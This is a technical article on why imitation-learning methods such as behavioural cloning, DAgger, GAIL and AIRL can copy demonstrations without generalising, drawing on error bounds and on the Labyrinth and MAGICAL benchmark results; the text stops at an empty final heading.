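# Why imitation-learning methods can copy demonstrations without generalising: memorisation and copycat failures in GAIL, AIRL and DAgger

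## How GAIL, AIRL and DAgger learn from an expert

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game character, learns a skill from records of an expert performing it. The expert may be a person with a joystick, a hand-written planning program or a neural network. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs a reward, a number given after each step that measures how well the agent is doing. Imitation learning suits tasks such as considerate driving, which is easy to record but very hard to score with a formula.

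Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a neural network only on the expert's recorded choices. Small errors can therefore lead the agent into situations the expert never recorded. DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this by having the expert supply the correct actions for situations the agent reaches during training. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) and AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) let the agent practise and reward it for behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's. Agents trained in these ways can still do well in the environment where the expert was recorded but fail when it changes, for example when a wall is moved. Whether this counts as a failure of the methods depends on what they were meant to guarantee.

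### A maze and a recording

Suppose an agent has to cross a small maze on a grid. The state is the cell the agent is in, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state. A rollout is one run of a policy from the entrance until the agent reaches the exit or runs out of time, and T is its length in steps. The expert walks the maze a few times, and each walk produces a demonstration, which is a list of the cells the expert visited, each paired with the move the expert made there.

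Behavioural cloning treats each recorded cell in the list as an input and the expert's move as the correct answer. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the usual method. Training shuffles all the pairs together, without keeping track of which walk they came from, and adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the expert's move in each recorded cell. For discrete moves, it minimises −ln π(a|s), the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy π gives to the expert's action a in state s. The agent does not enter the maze at any point during training.

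### Why small errors compound

A policy's mistakes change what it sees next, whereas an ordinary image classifier's mistakes have no effect on which image comes next. If a wrong turn puts the agent in a cell that appears nowhere in the demonstrations, its next move is a guess, which may take it further from the demonstrated states. This difference between the states in the training data and the states that the policy's own actions lead to is called covariate shift.

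A short argument shows how bad it can get. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's error rate on the cells the expert visits, averaged over the T steps. Until its first mistake the agent is exactly on the expert's path. So the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ, the error rate at that step. From then on nothing in the training data constrains the agent, and at worst it pays 1 for every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Adding up over all steps:

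extra cost ≤ ε₁T + ε₂T + … + ε_T·T = T × (Tε) = T²ε

With an error rate of 1% and T = 100, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is uninformative even for a policy that is right 99% of the time. The true worst case is a little milder. If the agent errs with probability 1% at each step and never finds its way back, about 63% of rollouts leave the path, and the average rollout spends about 37 of its 100 steps off it. For a 10-step maze the same calculation gives about half a step, so making the maze ten times longer increases the time off the path roughly seventyfold.

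In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state this bound, note that cloning does perform this badly on some problems, and propose DAgger as the remedy.

### DAgger: ask the expert about the learner's mistakes

DAgger is cloning inside a loop:

1. The expert performs the task, and supervised learning on the recording gives a first policy.
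2. The current policy runs in the environment (the expert can take some of the moves in early rounds), and a log keeps every state it reaches.
3. The expert looks at each logged state and supplies the action it would have taken there.
4. These new pairs join all the old ones, and supervised learning fits a fresh policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the policy that does best in validation is the result.

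In the maze, the agent takes a wrong turn into a dead end in round one. The expert labels the states the agent visited there with the actions that lead out, and these labels are in the training data by round two.

The bound on extra cost falls to uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To see why, suppose the expert's moves replace the learner's one at a time, starting from the last of the T moves. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the probability that learner and expert disagree at that step, so all T replacements change it by at most uTε. With ε at 1%, T = 100 and u = 2 (one step into a dead end, one step out), the bound is 2, against 100 for cloning.

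The comparison flatters DAgger somewhat, because the two error rates are different quantities. For cloning, ε is the error on the expert's states. For DAgger it is the error on the learner's own states, and 1% may be much harder to reach there. The linear bound also has conditions:

- The expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If a wrong step drops the agent through a one-way door with no exit behind it, u is about as large as T and the quadratic bound is back.
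- Some single policy in the chosen family must imitate the expert well on all the collected states together.
- The learning procedure must be "no-regret": over many rounds, its average loss must approach that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues secure this with a strongly convex loss, which suits the linear models in their experiments. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights.
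- The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and that assumes unlimited rollouts in each round. With a fixed number of rollouts per round, the proven requirement rises to the order of u²T².

In practice, DAgger has needed far fewer rounds. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a human's joystick inputs on a track floating in space. Cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and none included a recovery from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each with one lap of about 1,000 data points, the controller never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle because the expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so the data had no example of what to do right next to one.

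Those comparisons don't show whether DAgger does better because of where its labels come from or because it collects more of them. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tested this on one robot task, fetching objects out of a pile. Cloning on 26,373 labels scored 66.7% on 511 test scenes, and the first DAgger round raised that to 87.1%. After three rounds, DAgger had 111,555 labels and scored 90.7%. Cloning with the same number of labels, all from the expert's own runs, scored 78.8%. Extra labels therefore helped, but labelling the states that the learner visited added a further 11.9 percentage points.

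### How firm is the quadratic law?

Textbooks still teach the contrast between T² and T, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) uses it to justify DAgger for agents built on language models, but newer theory shows that it doesn't always hold. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss given above, whereas the older analysis counted wrong actions. They showed that the performance gap between the cloned policy and the expert also grows only linearly with T if the expert is deterministic, the policy family contains the expert, and the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, as nearly all neural policies do. Under these conditions, no interactive method can beat cloning in general without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap did not grow as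 episodes got longer.

The assumption that the policy family contains the expert can fail, for instance when the expert sees things the learner cannot. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found a strong dependence on episode length for cloning and a weaker one for DAgger. It suggests that this mismatch between the expert and the policy family, more than a shortage of data, may be the basic cause of compounding errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that in other settings, an error that looks acceptable by a standard supervised measure can grow as 2 to the power of the episode length, which is faster than quadratic. The assumptions of the T² bound rule out such growth, so the result must depend on a different way of measuring error or cost. T²ε is useful as a warning that cloning errors can compound, but it is a poor predictor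 of how much they will compound on a given task.

### GAIL: match how often the expert does what

DAgger needs an expert who will answer thousands of questions. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, assumed the opposite: a fixed set of demonstrations, no further access to the expert, and as much practice in the environment as the agent needs. Their method trains two networks in turn. One is the policy. The other is the discriminator D, a classifier that receives a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. One pass of the loop goes as follows:

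1. The current policy runs in the environment and produces a batch of state-action pairs.
2. The discriminator trains on this batch and on the expert's pairs, with the source of each pair as its label.
3. The discriminator's output on each of the agent's pairs becomes the reward for that step.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more of this reward, and the loop starts again.

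In the original notation a high D means "this came from the learner", and the quantity at stake is

E_learner[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where E stands for an average over the learner's or the expert's pairs. Training the discriminator pushes this expression up, and training the policy pushes it down. The last term pays the policy a small bonus for randomness, H, with weight λ, which Ho and Ermon set to zero on all but one of their tasks. The policy's cost at each step is log D. Most current software flips the labels, as Santana points out, so that a high D means "expert" and the reward is −ln(1 − D). The two versions are equivalent, and the flipped one is easier to read.

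The loop trains the learner to match the expert's occupancy measure. A policy's occupancy measure ρ(s, a) is how often it visits state s and takes action a there, with each successive step weighted by another factor of the discount γ. With the flipped labels, the best possible discriminator outputs D = ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_learner). Suppose the expert goes right from a certain cell in 3% of its steps and the learner in only 1%. Then D is 0.75 and the reward is −ln(1 − 0.75), about 1.39. With the frequencies reversed, D is 0.25 and the reward drops to 0.29. For a dead end that only the learner enters, both D and the reward are 0. Reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so the low reward in the dead end also counts against the turn that led there. Cloning scores each step separately, so it can't do this. Against the best discriminator, the policy minimises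 the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, analysed how this affects compounding errors, using the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) in place of T. The gap between expert and learner grows with the square of that horizon for cloning and in direct proportion to it for GAIL, so for γ = 0.99 the factors are 10,000 and 100. Here too, the factors multiply different errors (a mismatch in actions for cloning, a mismatch in occupancy for GAIL), and Xu and colleagues say they are not claiming that GAIL is better overall.

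Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, and it scored well above cloning on most of them. On the hardest, making a humanoid run, GAIL equalled the expert at every dataset size they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's score. On Reacher, an arm-reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also has to interact with the environment during training, and it took about as many steps there as reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert on the true reward.

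### AIRL: keep the reward

When GAIL succeeds completely, the two occupancy measures are equal and the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. The reward is then the same everywhere, so nobody could train a new agent on it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that would still be usable after training. Their method, AIRL, belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goal behind the expert's behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the difference as learning why the expert acts as it does instead of how. They see the benefit mainly where the dynamics or the task change and direct copying may fail.

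AIRL's training loop is similar to GAIL's. The policy produces a batch of trajectories, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the demonstrations. The reward is then calculated from the discriminator's output D as log D − log(1 − D), which is zero where D is 0.5 and positive where the behaviour looks more like the expert's. Any reinforcement learning method can use this reward to improve the policy, and the cycle repeats. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, AIRL's contains a separate reward term that can be used after training. In the maze, the hope is that this term rewards reaching the exit rather than going right in cell 7. An engineer could then move a wall and train a new policy from scratch on the recovered reward. Fu and colleagues report results comparable to GAIL's on ordinary benchmarks, where nothing changes between training and test.

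### What people use now

Most large robot systems use none of the three. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe them as relying mainly on cloning, typically with networks that generate a short sequence of future actions (an "action chunk") at a time. DAgger's idea survives in a form that is less work for the expert, who watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong instead of labelling every state. These corrections are added to the training data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns against treating fewer takeovers as progress if failures rise at the same time. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's survey still treats GAIL and its descendants as a standard branch of the field. The choice among the methods depends largely on which requirements are easiest to meet. Santana contrasts DAgger's need for continual access to the expert with GAIL's need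 for trial and error, which is risky on a physical robot and takes a lot of computation in simulation.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

All these methods promise to help with situations the expert did not record, and the word "unseen" covers at least three of them.

The agent may be in the same maze but in a cell that the expert never entered, which is covariate shift in the strict sense. The maze itself may be new, with walls or the exit in different places. Or the map may be the same but the actions may have different effects, which is a change of dynamics. For example, if the floor is icy, a step to the right may carry the agent two cells.

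The classical guarantees cover only the first case. T²ε, uTε and the GAIL bound all compare the learner with the expert in one fixed environment, where the effects of actions, the distribution of starting points and the definition of cost stay the same. DAgger gathers the expert's advice for off-path cells of this maze. If the wall next to cell 7 moves, the advice for cell 7 may be wrong, and a policy whose only input is its coordinates cannot detect the change. GAIL matches the expert's visiting frequencies in this maze, but the right frequencies would be different in another. For AIRL, Fu and colleagues prove a result about new dynamics under extra conditions, but it applies to the learned reward and not to the trained policy, so a policy has to be trained again in the new environment.

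If a program generates a random maze for each episode, the theory can treat the layout as part of the starting state, so a new maze from the same program counts as the same environment. The Mario experiment used randomly generated stages in this way. But the guarantee is then an average over all the layouts the program can generate, and ε has to be small over that whole range. A thousand recordings of one maze still sample only one layout. The guarantee doesn't cover mazes that the program could never generate.

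Changed dynamics need a separate theory. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies arbitrary shifts in the test dynamics in a modified problem where the learner also gets unlabelled trajectories from the new environment. For safety, the policy may abstain from acting.

### Memorisation and copycat behaviour

A policy can fail to learn the task in two ways. Both produce good scores on the expert's data, but their causes have little in common.

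Memorisation means reproducing stored actions or trajectories instead of working out what to do in the current situation. For example, an agent trained on demonstrations from one maze may in effect learn only the sequence "right, right, up, up". It crosses that maze perfectly, but if a wall is moved into its path, it walks into the wall. Such an agent has a large generalisation gap, which is its success rate in training conditions minus its success rate in held-out conditions.

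Memorising demonstrations need not be a defect. Park and Levine trained cloned policies on simulated manipulation tasks and found that prediction loss on held-out data rose, the usual sign of overfitting, while the success rate generally held steady or kept rising. One of their hypotheses is that an overfitted policy follows the nearest recorded motion closely and so stays near states that the data cover. If that is right (they have only indirect evidence so far), memorisation helps a policy avoid drifting into unfamiliar states but does not help it handle a layout that resembles no recording.

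A policy can show copycat behaviour only if its input includes the recent past. Designers often include the last few observations or actions because a single camera frame does not show speed; the Mario player's input included its last six actions. If the expert's route through the maze has 20 moves and three turns, 16 of the 19 moves after the first repeat the one before. A policy that always repeats the previous action therefore predicts the expert correctly on 84% of those moves without looking at the walls. When it runs by itself, it hits the wall at the first corner, even in the maze where the expert made the recording.

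A rollout in the original maze exposes a copycat policy at once. A new layout is the wrong test, because the copycat fails in both mazes and its generalisation gap can be close to zero. Held-out demonstrations do not expose it either, because the expert goes straight most of the time in those too, and repeating the previous action scores about as well as it did in training. The rollout in the original maze does not expose a memorising policy, though, since it is the one test such a policy is sure to pass.

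## Mazes that differ between training and test: the Labyrinth experiments

Only a test in a changed maze can expose a memorising policy, and the usual imitation-learning benchmarks change very little between training and test. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) measured this difference in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*. They then built Labyrinth, a maze environment where they control exactly what changes, and ran six imitation methods in it, including GAIL and DAgger. Almost every agent failed in new mazes, but memorisation explains only part of that failure.

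### Passing a benchmark with a recording

Most benchmarks begin each episode from a slightly different random state, and researchers usually count a new start as an unseen condition. In MountainCar, for example, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb out. The score drops by one point each step, and an average of −110 or better counts as solved. Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one successful episode, which scored −106.45, and replayed its actions in 100 new episodes, ignoring the car's state. The replays averaged −104.87. They worked because the starts are nearly identical. Across 100,000 starts, the average distance to the closest training start was about 0.002, on a track 1.8 units long. A single recorded sequence also matched the expert in CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

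For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they wrote a program that found the most similar state in the expert's data at each step and repeated the action stored with it. The program scored about 3,530, compared with 3,536 for the expert. Hopper and MountainCar were among the nine tasks on which Ho and Ermon first tested GAIL.

A high score is evidence of skill only if an agent without that skill would score lower. In MountainCar, a policy that has learned to use momentum and a recording of actions that ignores the car's position both pass. Running more episodes doesn't distinguish them, because every episode starts within the same narrow range. Averaging can also hide a failure. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) point out in *Beyond Mimicry* that an agent may start somewhere unfamiliar, wander into a state it knows and repeat memorised actions from there, so even a success from a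 new start may owe little to generalisation.

The two checks concern the tests and do not show how trained networks produce their scores. Experiments on robot diffusion policies test whether the policy itself works by lookup.

### The design of Labyrinth

A Labyrinth maze is a small grid, 5×5 in the main experiment. The agent sees it from above as an image, with the start tile in red, the goal in blue and the agent as a green diamond. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and trying to move into a wall uses up a step without changing its position. The environment also has versions with locked doors, breakable ice and a restricted view, but the results below are all for plain navigation.

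The software stores each maze as a graph, with tiles as nodes and open passages as edges, so it can calculate the best move from any tile. It also computes a hash of each wall layout to find and reject duplicates. Gavenski and Rodrigues generated 100 training, 100 validation and 100 test mazes, with no layout in common. The 3×3 sets have 32 mazes each. The demonstrations follow shortest paths from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, so most of the expert's moves are "up" or "right".

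The test is fair because the agent sees the whole maze, and breadth-first search, a textbook procedure that spreads outwards from the start one tile at a time, can solve any such maze. Two further tests keep the wall layouts but move the start, or both the start and the goal.

These are the success rates for the three methods most relevant here, meaning the percentage of mazes in which the agent reached the goal:

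| Maze size | Method | Training mazes | Test mazes | Start moved | Start and goal moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | BC | 53 | 66 | 56 | 13 |
| 3×3 | DAgger | 66 | 56 | 53 | 6 |
| 3×3 | GAIL | 59 | 56 | 63 | 13 |
| 4×4 | BC | 34 | 37 | 43 | 6 |
| 4×4 | DAgger | 34 | 34 | 46 | 3 |
| 4×4 | GAIL | 33 | 36 | 44 | 4 |
| 5×5 | BC | 37 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| 5×5 | DAgger | 57 | 4 | 62 | 0 |
| 5×5 | GAIL | 61 | 3 | 68 | 0 |

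The other three methods did no better in the 5×5 test mazes. BCO, which clones an expert after guessing its actions from the sequence of states, solved 3%. IUPE, a relative of BCO that adds exploration, solved 5%, and SQIL, which uses reinforcement learning with a fixed reward for demonstrated steps, solved none. Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that methods with a supervised loss generalise better than those based on inverse reinforcement learning. They put DAgger in the second group, although it is supervised too. The test scores don't support any ranking, because with 100 mazes the difference between 2% and 5% is three mazes, which is well within chance.

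### All or nothing

The average rewards give a clue to how the agents fail. An agent earns 1 for arriving by the shortest route, slightly less for arriving by a detour, and −4 for never arriving. GAIL's average in the 5×5 test mazes was −3.85, which is what three perfect runs and 97 failures would give (0.03 × 1 − 0.97 × 4). The agents that arrived almost always took the shortest route.

A policy with no memory that always takes its most probable action would get stuck after walking into a wall, because the image stays the same and it repeats the move until time runs out. Returning to any earlier tile would also trap it, because it would repeat the moves that brought it back. It therefore needs at least eight good moves in a row to get from corner to corner. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, the success rate is about p⁸. A success rate of 61% corresponds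 to p of about 0.94, and 3% to about 0.65. So the GAIL agent may still have chosen correctly on most tiles in new mazes, although tossing a coin between "up" and "right" would be correct roughly half the time.

### Moving the start and the goal

Moving only the start did not hurt performance. In the 5×5 mazes, all three methods did slightly better than from the original corner, with GAIL improving by seven points, probably because the trip became shorter. The original start is the farthest tile from the goal, ignoring walls, and an agent that starts on a demonstrated path can follow the rest of it as recorded. The result shows that the agents were not replaying a fixed sequence from the first move, but it is limited evidence about whether they could plan a route.

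None of the six methods solved a single 5×5 maze when the start and goal were both moved, even though the walls stayed the same. The demonstrations explain much of this failure. The goal was in the top-right corner in every one of them, so "go to the blue tile" and "go to the top-right corner" fit the data equally well. The demonstrations also contain few examples in which "down" or "left" is correct, whereas mazes with random starts and goals require all four moves about equally often. Some researchers now treat this as a data-collection problem. *Missing Bridges* (2026) starts from demonstrations that cover only some pairs of start and goal, and aims to succeed on the missing pairs too by letting the agent ask an expert for a limited number of extra demonstrations between chosen states.

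SQIL was the worst method in most conditions, but the best in the smaller mazes with the start and goal moved, at 31% in 3×3 and 21% in 4×4. It had also learned the demonstrated behaviour least well in most conditions, and a policy with a weaker tendency to go up and right performs less badly when going up and right no longer works.

### Why DAgger's extra labels did not help

DAgger outperformed cloning in the mazes it trained on. It solved 57% of the 5×5 training mazes, compared with 37% for cloning, and 62% compared with 40% when the start was moved. In new mazes it had almost no advantage, solving 4% compared with cloning's 2%.

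The protocol explains this, because Gavenski and Rodrigues loaded only the training mazes during practice to stop any method from seeing extra layouts. When DAgger took a wrong turn, the expert labelled a dead end in one of those 100 mazes. With start and goal fixed, the images differ only in the walls and the agent's position, so 100 mazes of 24 non-goal tiles give at most 2,400 distinct images to label. The shortest paths already cover at least 800 of them. DAgger could therefore at most triple the number of labelled images, while the number of wall layouts stayed at 100.

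A theorem in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) makes the distinction precise for behavioural cloning. Suppose the expert demonstrates each of m tasks (here, mazes) n times. The bound on the learner's shortfall has one part proportional to 1/n and another proportional to √(I/m), where I measures how much the expert knows about the particular task while demonstrating it. More demonstrations in the same mazes reduce only the first part, so reducing the second takes more mazes or an expert that relies less on the details of each one. The theorem doesn't cover DAgger, but the same reasoning suggests why corrections in old mazes are a poor substitute for new mazes.

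The protocol allows a controlled comparison between methods, but it prevents DAgger from training on new mazes, as it could in practice. The Labyrinth expert is a path-finding program that can label any maze with very little computation, so DAgger could have practised in a new maze every episode, as Ross and colleagues' agent did with randomly generated stages of Super Mario Bros. The 4% result is for a DAgger agent that practised only in its training mazes.

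### Did GAIL practise at all?

Gavenski and Rodrigues list GAIL among the offline methods, which they define as methods that do not interact with the environment during training. That classification does not fit the original algorithm or the version in the `imitation` software library, because both train on the policy's own trajectories. In a later paper, *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026), Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues also say that adversarial methods collect samples by playing in the environment.

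If "offline" is a mistake, GAIL's agent practised in the training mazes, and the method had the same limitation as DAgger. Its discriminator learned what expert behaviour looks like in 100 layouts and could reward the agent only in those layouts. If the label is accurate, the experiment tested a variant that lacks GAIL's main way of limiting compounding errors. GAIL's training score is close to DAgger's and well above cloning's, which fits the first explanation better but doesn't prove it.

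AIRL was not among the six methods. Reusing its learned reward would have required training a new policy in each test maze, which the protocol did not allow.

### Memorisation or underfitting?

GAIL and DAgger did not fully memorise the demonstrations, although GAIL's fall from 61% in the training mazes to 3% in the test mazes looks like memorisation. In a training maze, every image along the demonstrated path appears exactly as it was recorded, and the same move always has the same effect, so an agent that looked up the stored move for each image would reach the goal in all 100 mazes. GAIL failed in 39 of them and DAgger in 43.

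The 4×4 results fit the memorisation explanation even less well. BC, DAgger and GAIL solved 33% or 34% of the training mazes and between 34% and 37% of the test mazes, so the generalisation gap was zero or slightly negative. Gavenski and Rodrigues describe these agents as limited in their ability to go beyond memorised demonstrations, but memorisation would have raised scores only in the training mazes. Similarly low scores in training and test mazes suggest underfitting, meaning the network has not properly learned even the training data. BCO and SQIL also solved 34% of the training mazes. All five methods may have scored so similarly because they learned the same crude habit, such as favouring one route that is open in about a third of mazes.

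Scores in 3×3 mazes are weak evidence of whether a method generalises. As Gavenski and Rodrigues note, small mazes with different walls often share the same route to the goal, and each score is based on only 32 mazes.

The agents only partly learned the 5×5 training mazes, and what they learned carried over to almost none of the new ones.

### A better encoder and longer training

To find out whether the task was simply too hard, Gavenski and Rodrigues gave behavioural cloning more resources. In the main experiment, training lasted 1,000 epochs (full passes through the demonstrations), and every method used the same small encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features. Its design comes from the Deep Q-Network, an early Atari-playing agent. They trained cloning for 10,000 epochs, and they also tried ResNet-18, a much deeper network for image recognition. The success rates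 in 5×5 mazes, in percent, were:

| Cloning with | Training | Validation | Test | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder, 1,000 epochs | 37 | 6 | 2 | 35 |
| Small encoder, 10,000 epochs | 100 | 41 | 34 | 66 |
| ResNet-18 encoder | 100 | 56 | 53 | 47 |

With longer training on the same 100 mazes, the same method's success rate in new mazes rose from 2% to 53%. The gap between training and test success nearly doubled, because training success rose even faster. The gap alone is therefore misleading, since the agent got better at both reproducing every demonstration and generalising to new layouts.

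The agents probably struggled partly because the walls were hard to detect. A policy that cannot detect a wall will walk into it, however well it has learned to navigate. The agents received images of 64×64 pixels, in which a tile of a 5×5 maze is about 13 pixels wide and a wall is much thinner. The small encoder's first layer summarises patches of 8×8 pixels. Gavenski and Rodrigues published the images at 600×600 partly because walls can disappear when an image shrinks.

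They also examined the networks trained with supervised losses by finding the training images that each network encoded most similarly to a new image. The closest matches often showed the agent in a different position but with similar walls around it. These networks were therefore reacting to nearby walls, which is more useful than memorising a move for each tile. That approach works in any maze unless the right move depends on a dead end several tiles away.

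Gavenski and Rodrigues argue that even the stronger network does not learn to navigate, because its success in training does not fully carry over to the test mazes. That seems too harsh, since the agent solves 53 of 100 unfamiliar mazes, which by the p⁸ estimate means it gets about 92% of moves right. But the same route may solve some of the test mazes. Replaying the most successful fixed sequence of moves in all 100 would show how many. Gavenski and Rodrigues ran this kind of check in MountainCar but report none for the mazes.

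They gave only cloning the extra training and the larger encoder. We do not know how GAIL and DAgger would perform with them, so we cannot tell from the 3% and 4% how much of the failure is due to those algorithms. The cloning results do show that a large part of the original failure came from the network and the length of training.

### When longer training does not help

Longer training does not always improve generalisation. Zisselman and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train a policy on human play in 200 mazes from Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. The policy, which also used a ResNet encoder, scored close to the maximum on the training levels, but its score on unseen levels fell slightly as training continued. Procgen varies the colours and the position of the goal as well as the walls, which may be why fitting the training levels more closely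 did not help.

Their remedy was to hide most of the maze from a second group of expert players, who could see only the area around their character and had to search for the goal. These players took 52 steps on average, against 29 for players with the full view. The recordings still contained the complete image, so both learners had the same kind of input, and both did about equally well on the training levels. On unseen levels, the policy cloned from the restricted players kept improving with training. The extra steps alone do not explain this, because the policy cloned from the full-view players still overfitted when Zisselman and colleagues gave it enough extra recordings to match the total number of steps.

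A person who sees the whole maze plans the route mentally and then walks it, so the recording shows the route but not the search for it. The right route for one maze is often wrong for the next. A person who has to search shows the learner what to do at a junction or after a dead end, which applies in almost any maze. In the theorem, restricting the expert's view makes I smaller. The learner needs some memory to copy a search, because what to do next depends on where it has already been, so Zisselman and colleagues gave their policies a recurrent layer. They found a similar effect with a real robot arm that fits pegs into holes. After training on a square and a star, the policy cloned from ordinary experts inserted an unseen plus-shaped peg in 20% of attempts and an ellipse in 17%. The policy cloned from experts who could not see the hole succeeded in 100% and 96% of attempts.

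Labyrinth's demonstrations are at the other extreme because the expert knows the entire graph and always takes the shortest path. By this reasoning, they are particularly poor training data for solving new mazes.

The architecture of the learner matters too. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained a network that repeatedly updates every cell of a grid using only the neighbouring cells, so that a path can spread step by step from start to goal. The network was tested on 1,000 mazes, each 30×30, of a kind it had not trained on. Without further training, it found a valid path in all of them and the shortest path in 99.4%. It marks a route on a map rather than acting one move at a time, so it is not an imitation agent, but it shows that a network can learn a path-finding procedure from examples and apply it to new layouts. Labyrinth's small convolutional encoder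 has to choose a move in a single pass through a few layers, with no comparable way to trace a long route.

### Follow-ups in 2026

The same group's later work has not yet repeated the Labyrinth experiment with stronger versions of GAIL or DAgger. Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues proposed a new method for learning from states alone and tested it on Hopper and four other standard control tasks, using 10,000 starts absent from training. The method scored 3,573 on Hopper, slightly above the expert's 3,530, and they take its low variation between episodes as a sign of better generalisation. The earlier lookup result weakens that inference, because a new start in Hopper can be close enough to a recorded one for the stored action to work.

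*Beyond Mimicry* is a position paper without experiments. It calls current imitation agents "sophisticated memorisation machines", which goes further than the Labyrinth results allow, given the underfitting and the gains from a better encoder. Its practical proposal is to replace the single test score with a "generalisation boundary". A researcher changes the training environment by measured amounts, finds the success rate at each distance, and reports the largest distance at which success is still at or above a chosen threshold:

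boundary(p) = the largest distance d at which success(d) ≥ p

In a maze, the distance could be the number of walls added or removed, which Labyrinth's graphs would make easy to control. This measure would distinguish an agent that can handle one changed wall from one that can handle ten, even if both fail in completely new mazes. Under this definition, however, an agent that succeeds in 90% of mazes with one changed wall, 40% with two and 90% with three has a boundary of three walls at a 90% threshold, despite failing in most mazes with two. Reporting the success rate for each number of changed walls would avoid this problem.

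*The Imitator Game* (2026) is a benchmark for robots that watch a video demonstration before they act. Its memorisation check places the robot in a scene from training but shows it a video of a different task. If the robot still performs the task it learned in that scene, the policy has relied on the familiar scene and ignored the demonstration.

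## Demonstrations in one setting, tests in altered ones: the MAGICAL experiments

Gavenski and Rodrigues's Labyrinth agents learned from 100 wall layouts and still failed in new mazes. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) had earlier trained agents on a single layout per task, then tested them with one feature changed at a time. This was one of the first systematic tests of what imitation agents carry over to an altered setting. GAIL and behavioural cloning coped with small shifts in position and most new block shapes, but usually failed when the layout or colours changed.

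### One scene per task

MAGICAL consists of eight simulated tasks on a flat, square workspace, where a small robot with a gripper drives around and pushes coloured blocks. In MoveToRegion, the robot only has to drive into a coloured rectangle. In MoveToCorner, it pushes a block to the opposite corner. In FixColour, several rectangles contain one block each, and the robot must push out the only block whose colour doesn't match its rectangle. In the hardest tasks, it must sort blocks into clusters by colour or shape.

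Every demonstration of a task starts from the same scene. Toyer and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations per task, deliberately using several strategies, and each training run used ten of them. They trained each method five times per task with different random seeds, then ran each trained policy 100 times in every test setting. A score of 0 is what an agent would get for doing nothing, and 1 is the score of a perfect demonstrator. The test settings were:

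- **Jitter:** the robot and all objects move by up to 5% of the possible range.
- **Layout:** the robot and all objects start in random places.
- **Colour** or **Shape:** the blocks get new colours or new shapes.
- **CountPlus:** the number of blocks changes, along with their colours, shapes and positions.
- **Dynamics:** friction and motor strength change slightly.
- **All:** every applicable change happens at once.

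The average scores across tasks were:

| Method | Demonstration setting | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

GAIL's scores on the individual tasks average 0.70 when the dynamics are altered and 0.09 when the number of blocks changes. The 0.09 is weak evidence that the number of blocks causes the failure, because the blocks' positions change too.

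Scores vary widely between tasks. GAIL's average of 0.72 has a standard deviation of 0.35. In the demonstration setting, it scored at least 0.94 on five tasks, but only 0.12 on sorting by colour, 0.33 on arranging blocks in a line and 0.44 on sorting by shape. The tasks GAIL had mastered are more informative about generalisation, because an agent that never learned the demonstrated behaviour can't show whether that behaviour generalises. With a new layout, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.71 on MoveToRegion, from 0.99 to 0.32 on FixColour and from 0.98 to 0.10 on FindDupe, where the robot has to find a copy of a given block.

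The shape average is misleading in a different way. New shapes barely lowered GAIL's score on most tasks, but the score dropped from 0.44 to 0.01 when the task was to sort by shape.

### What the agents did

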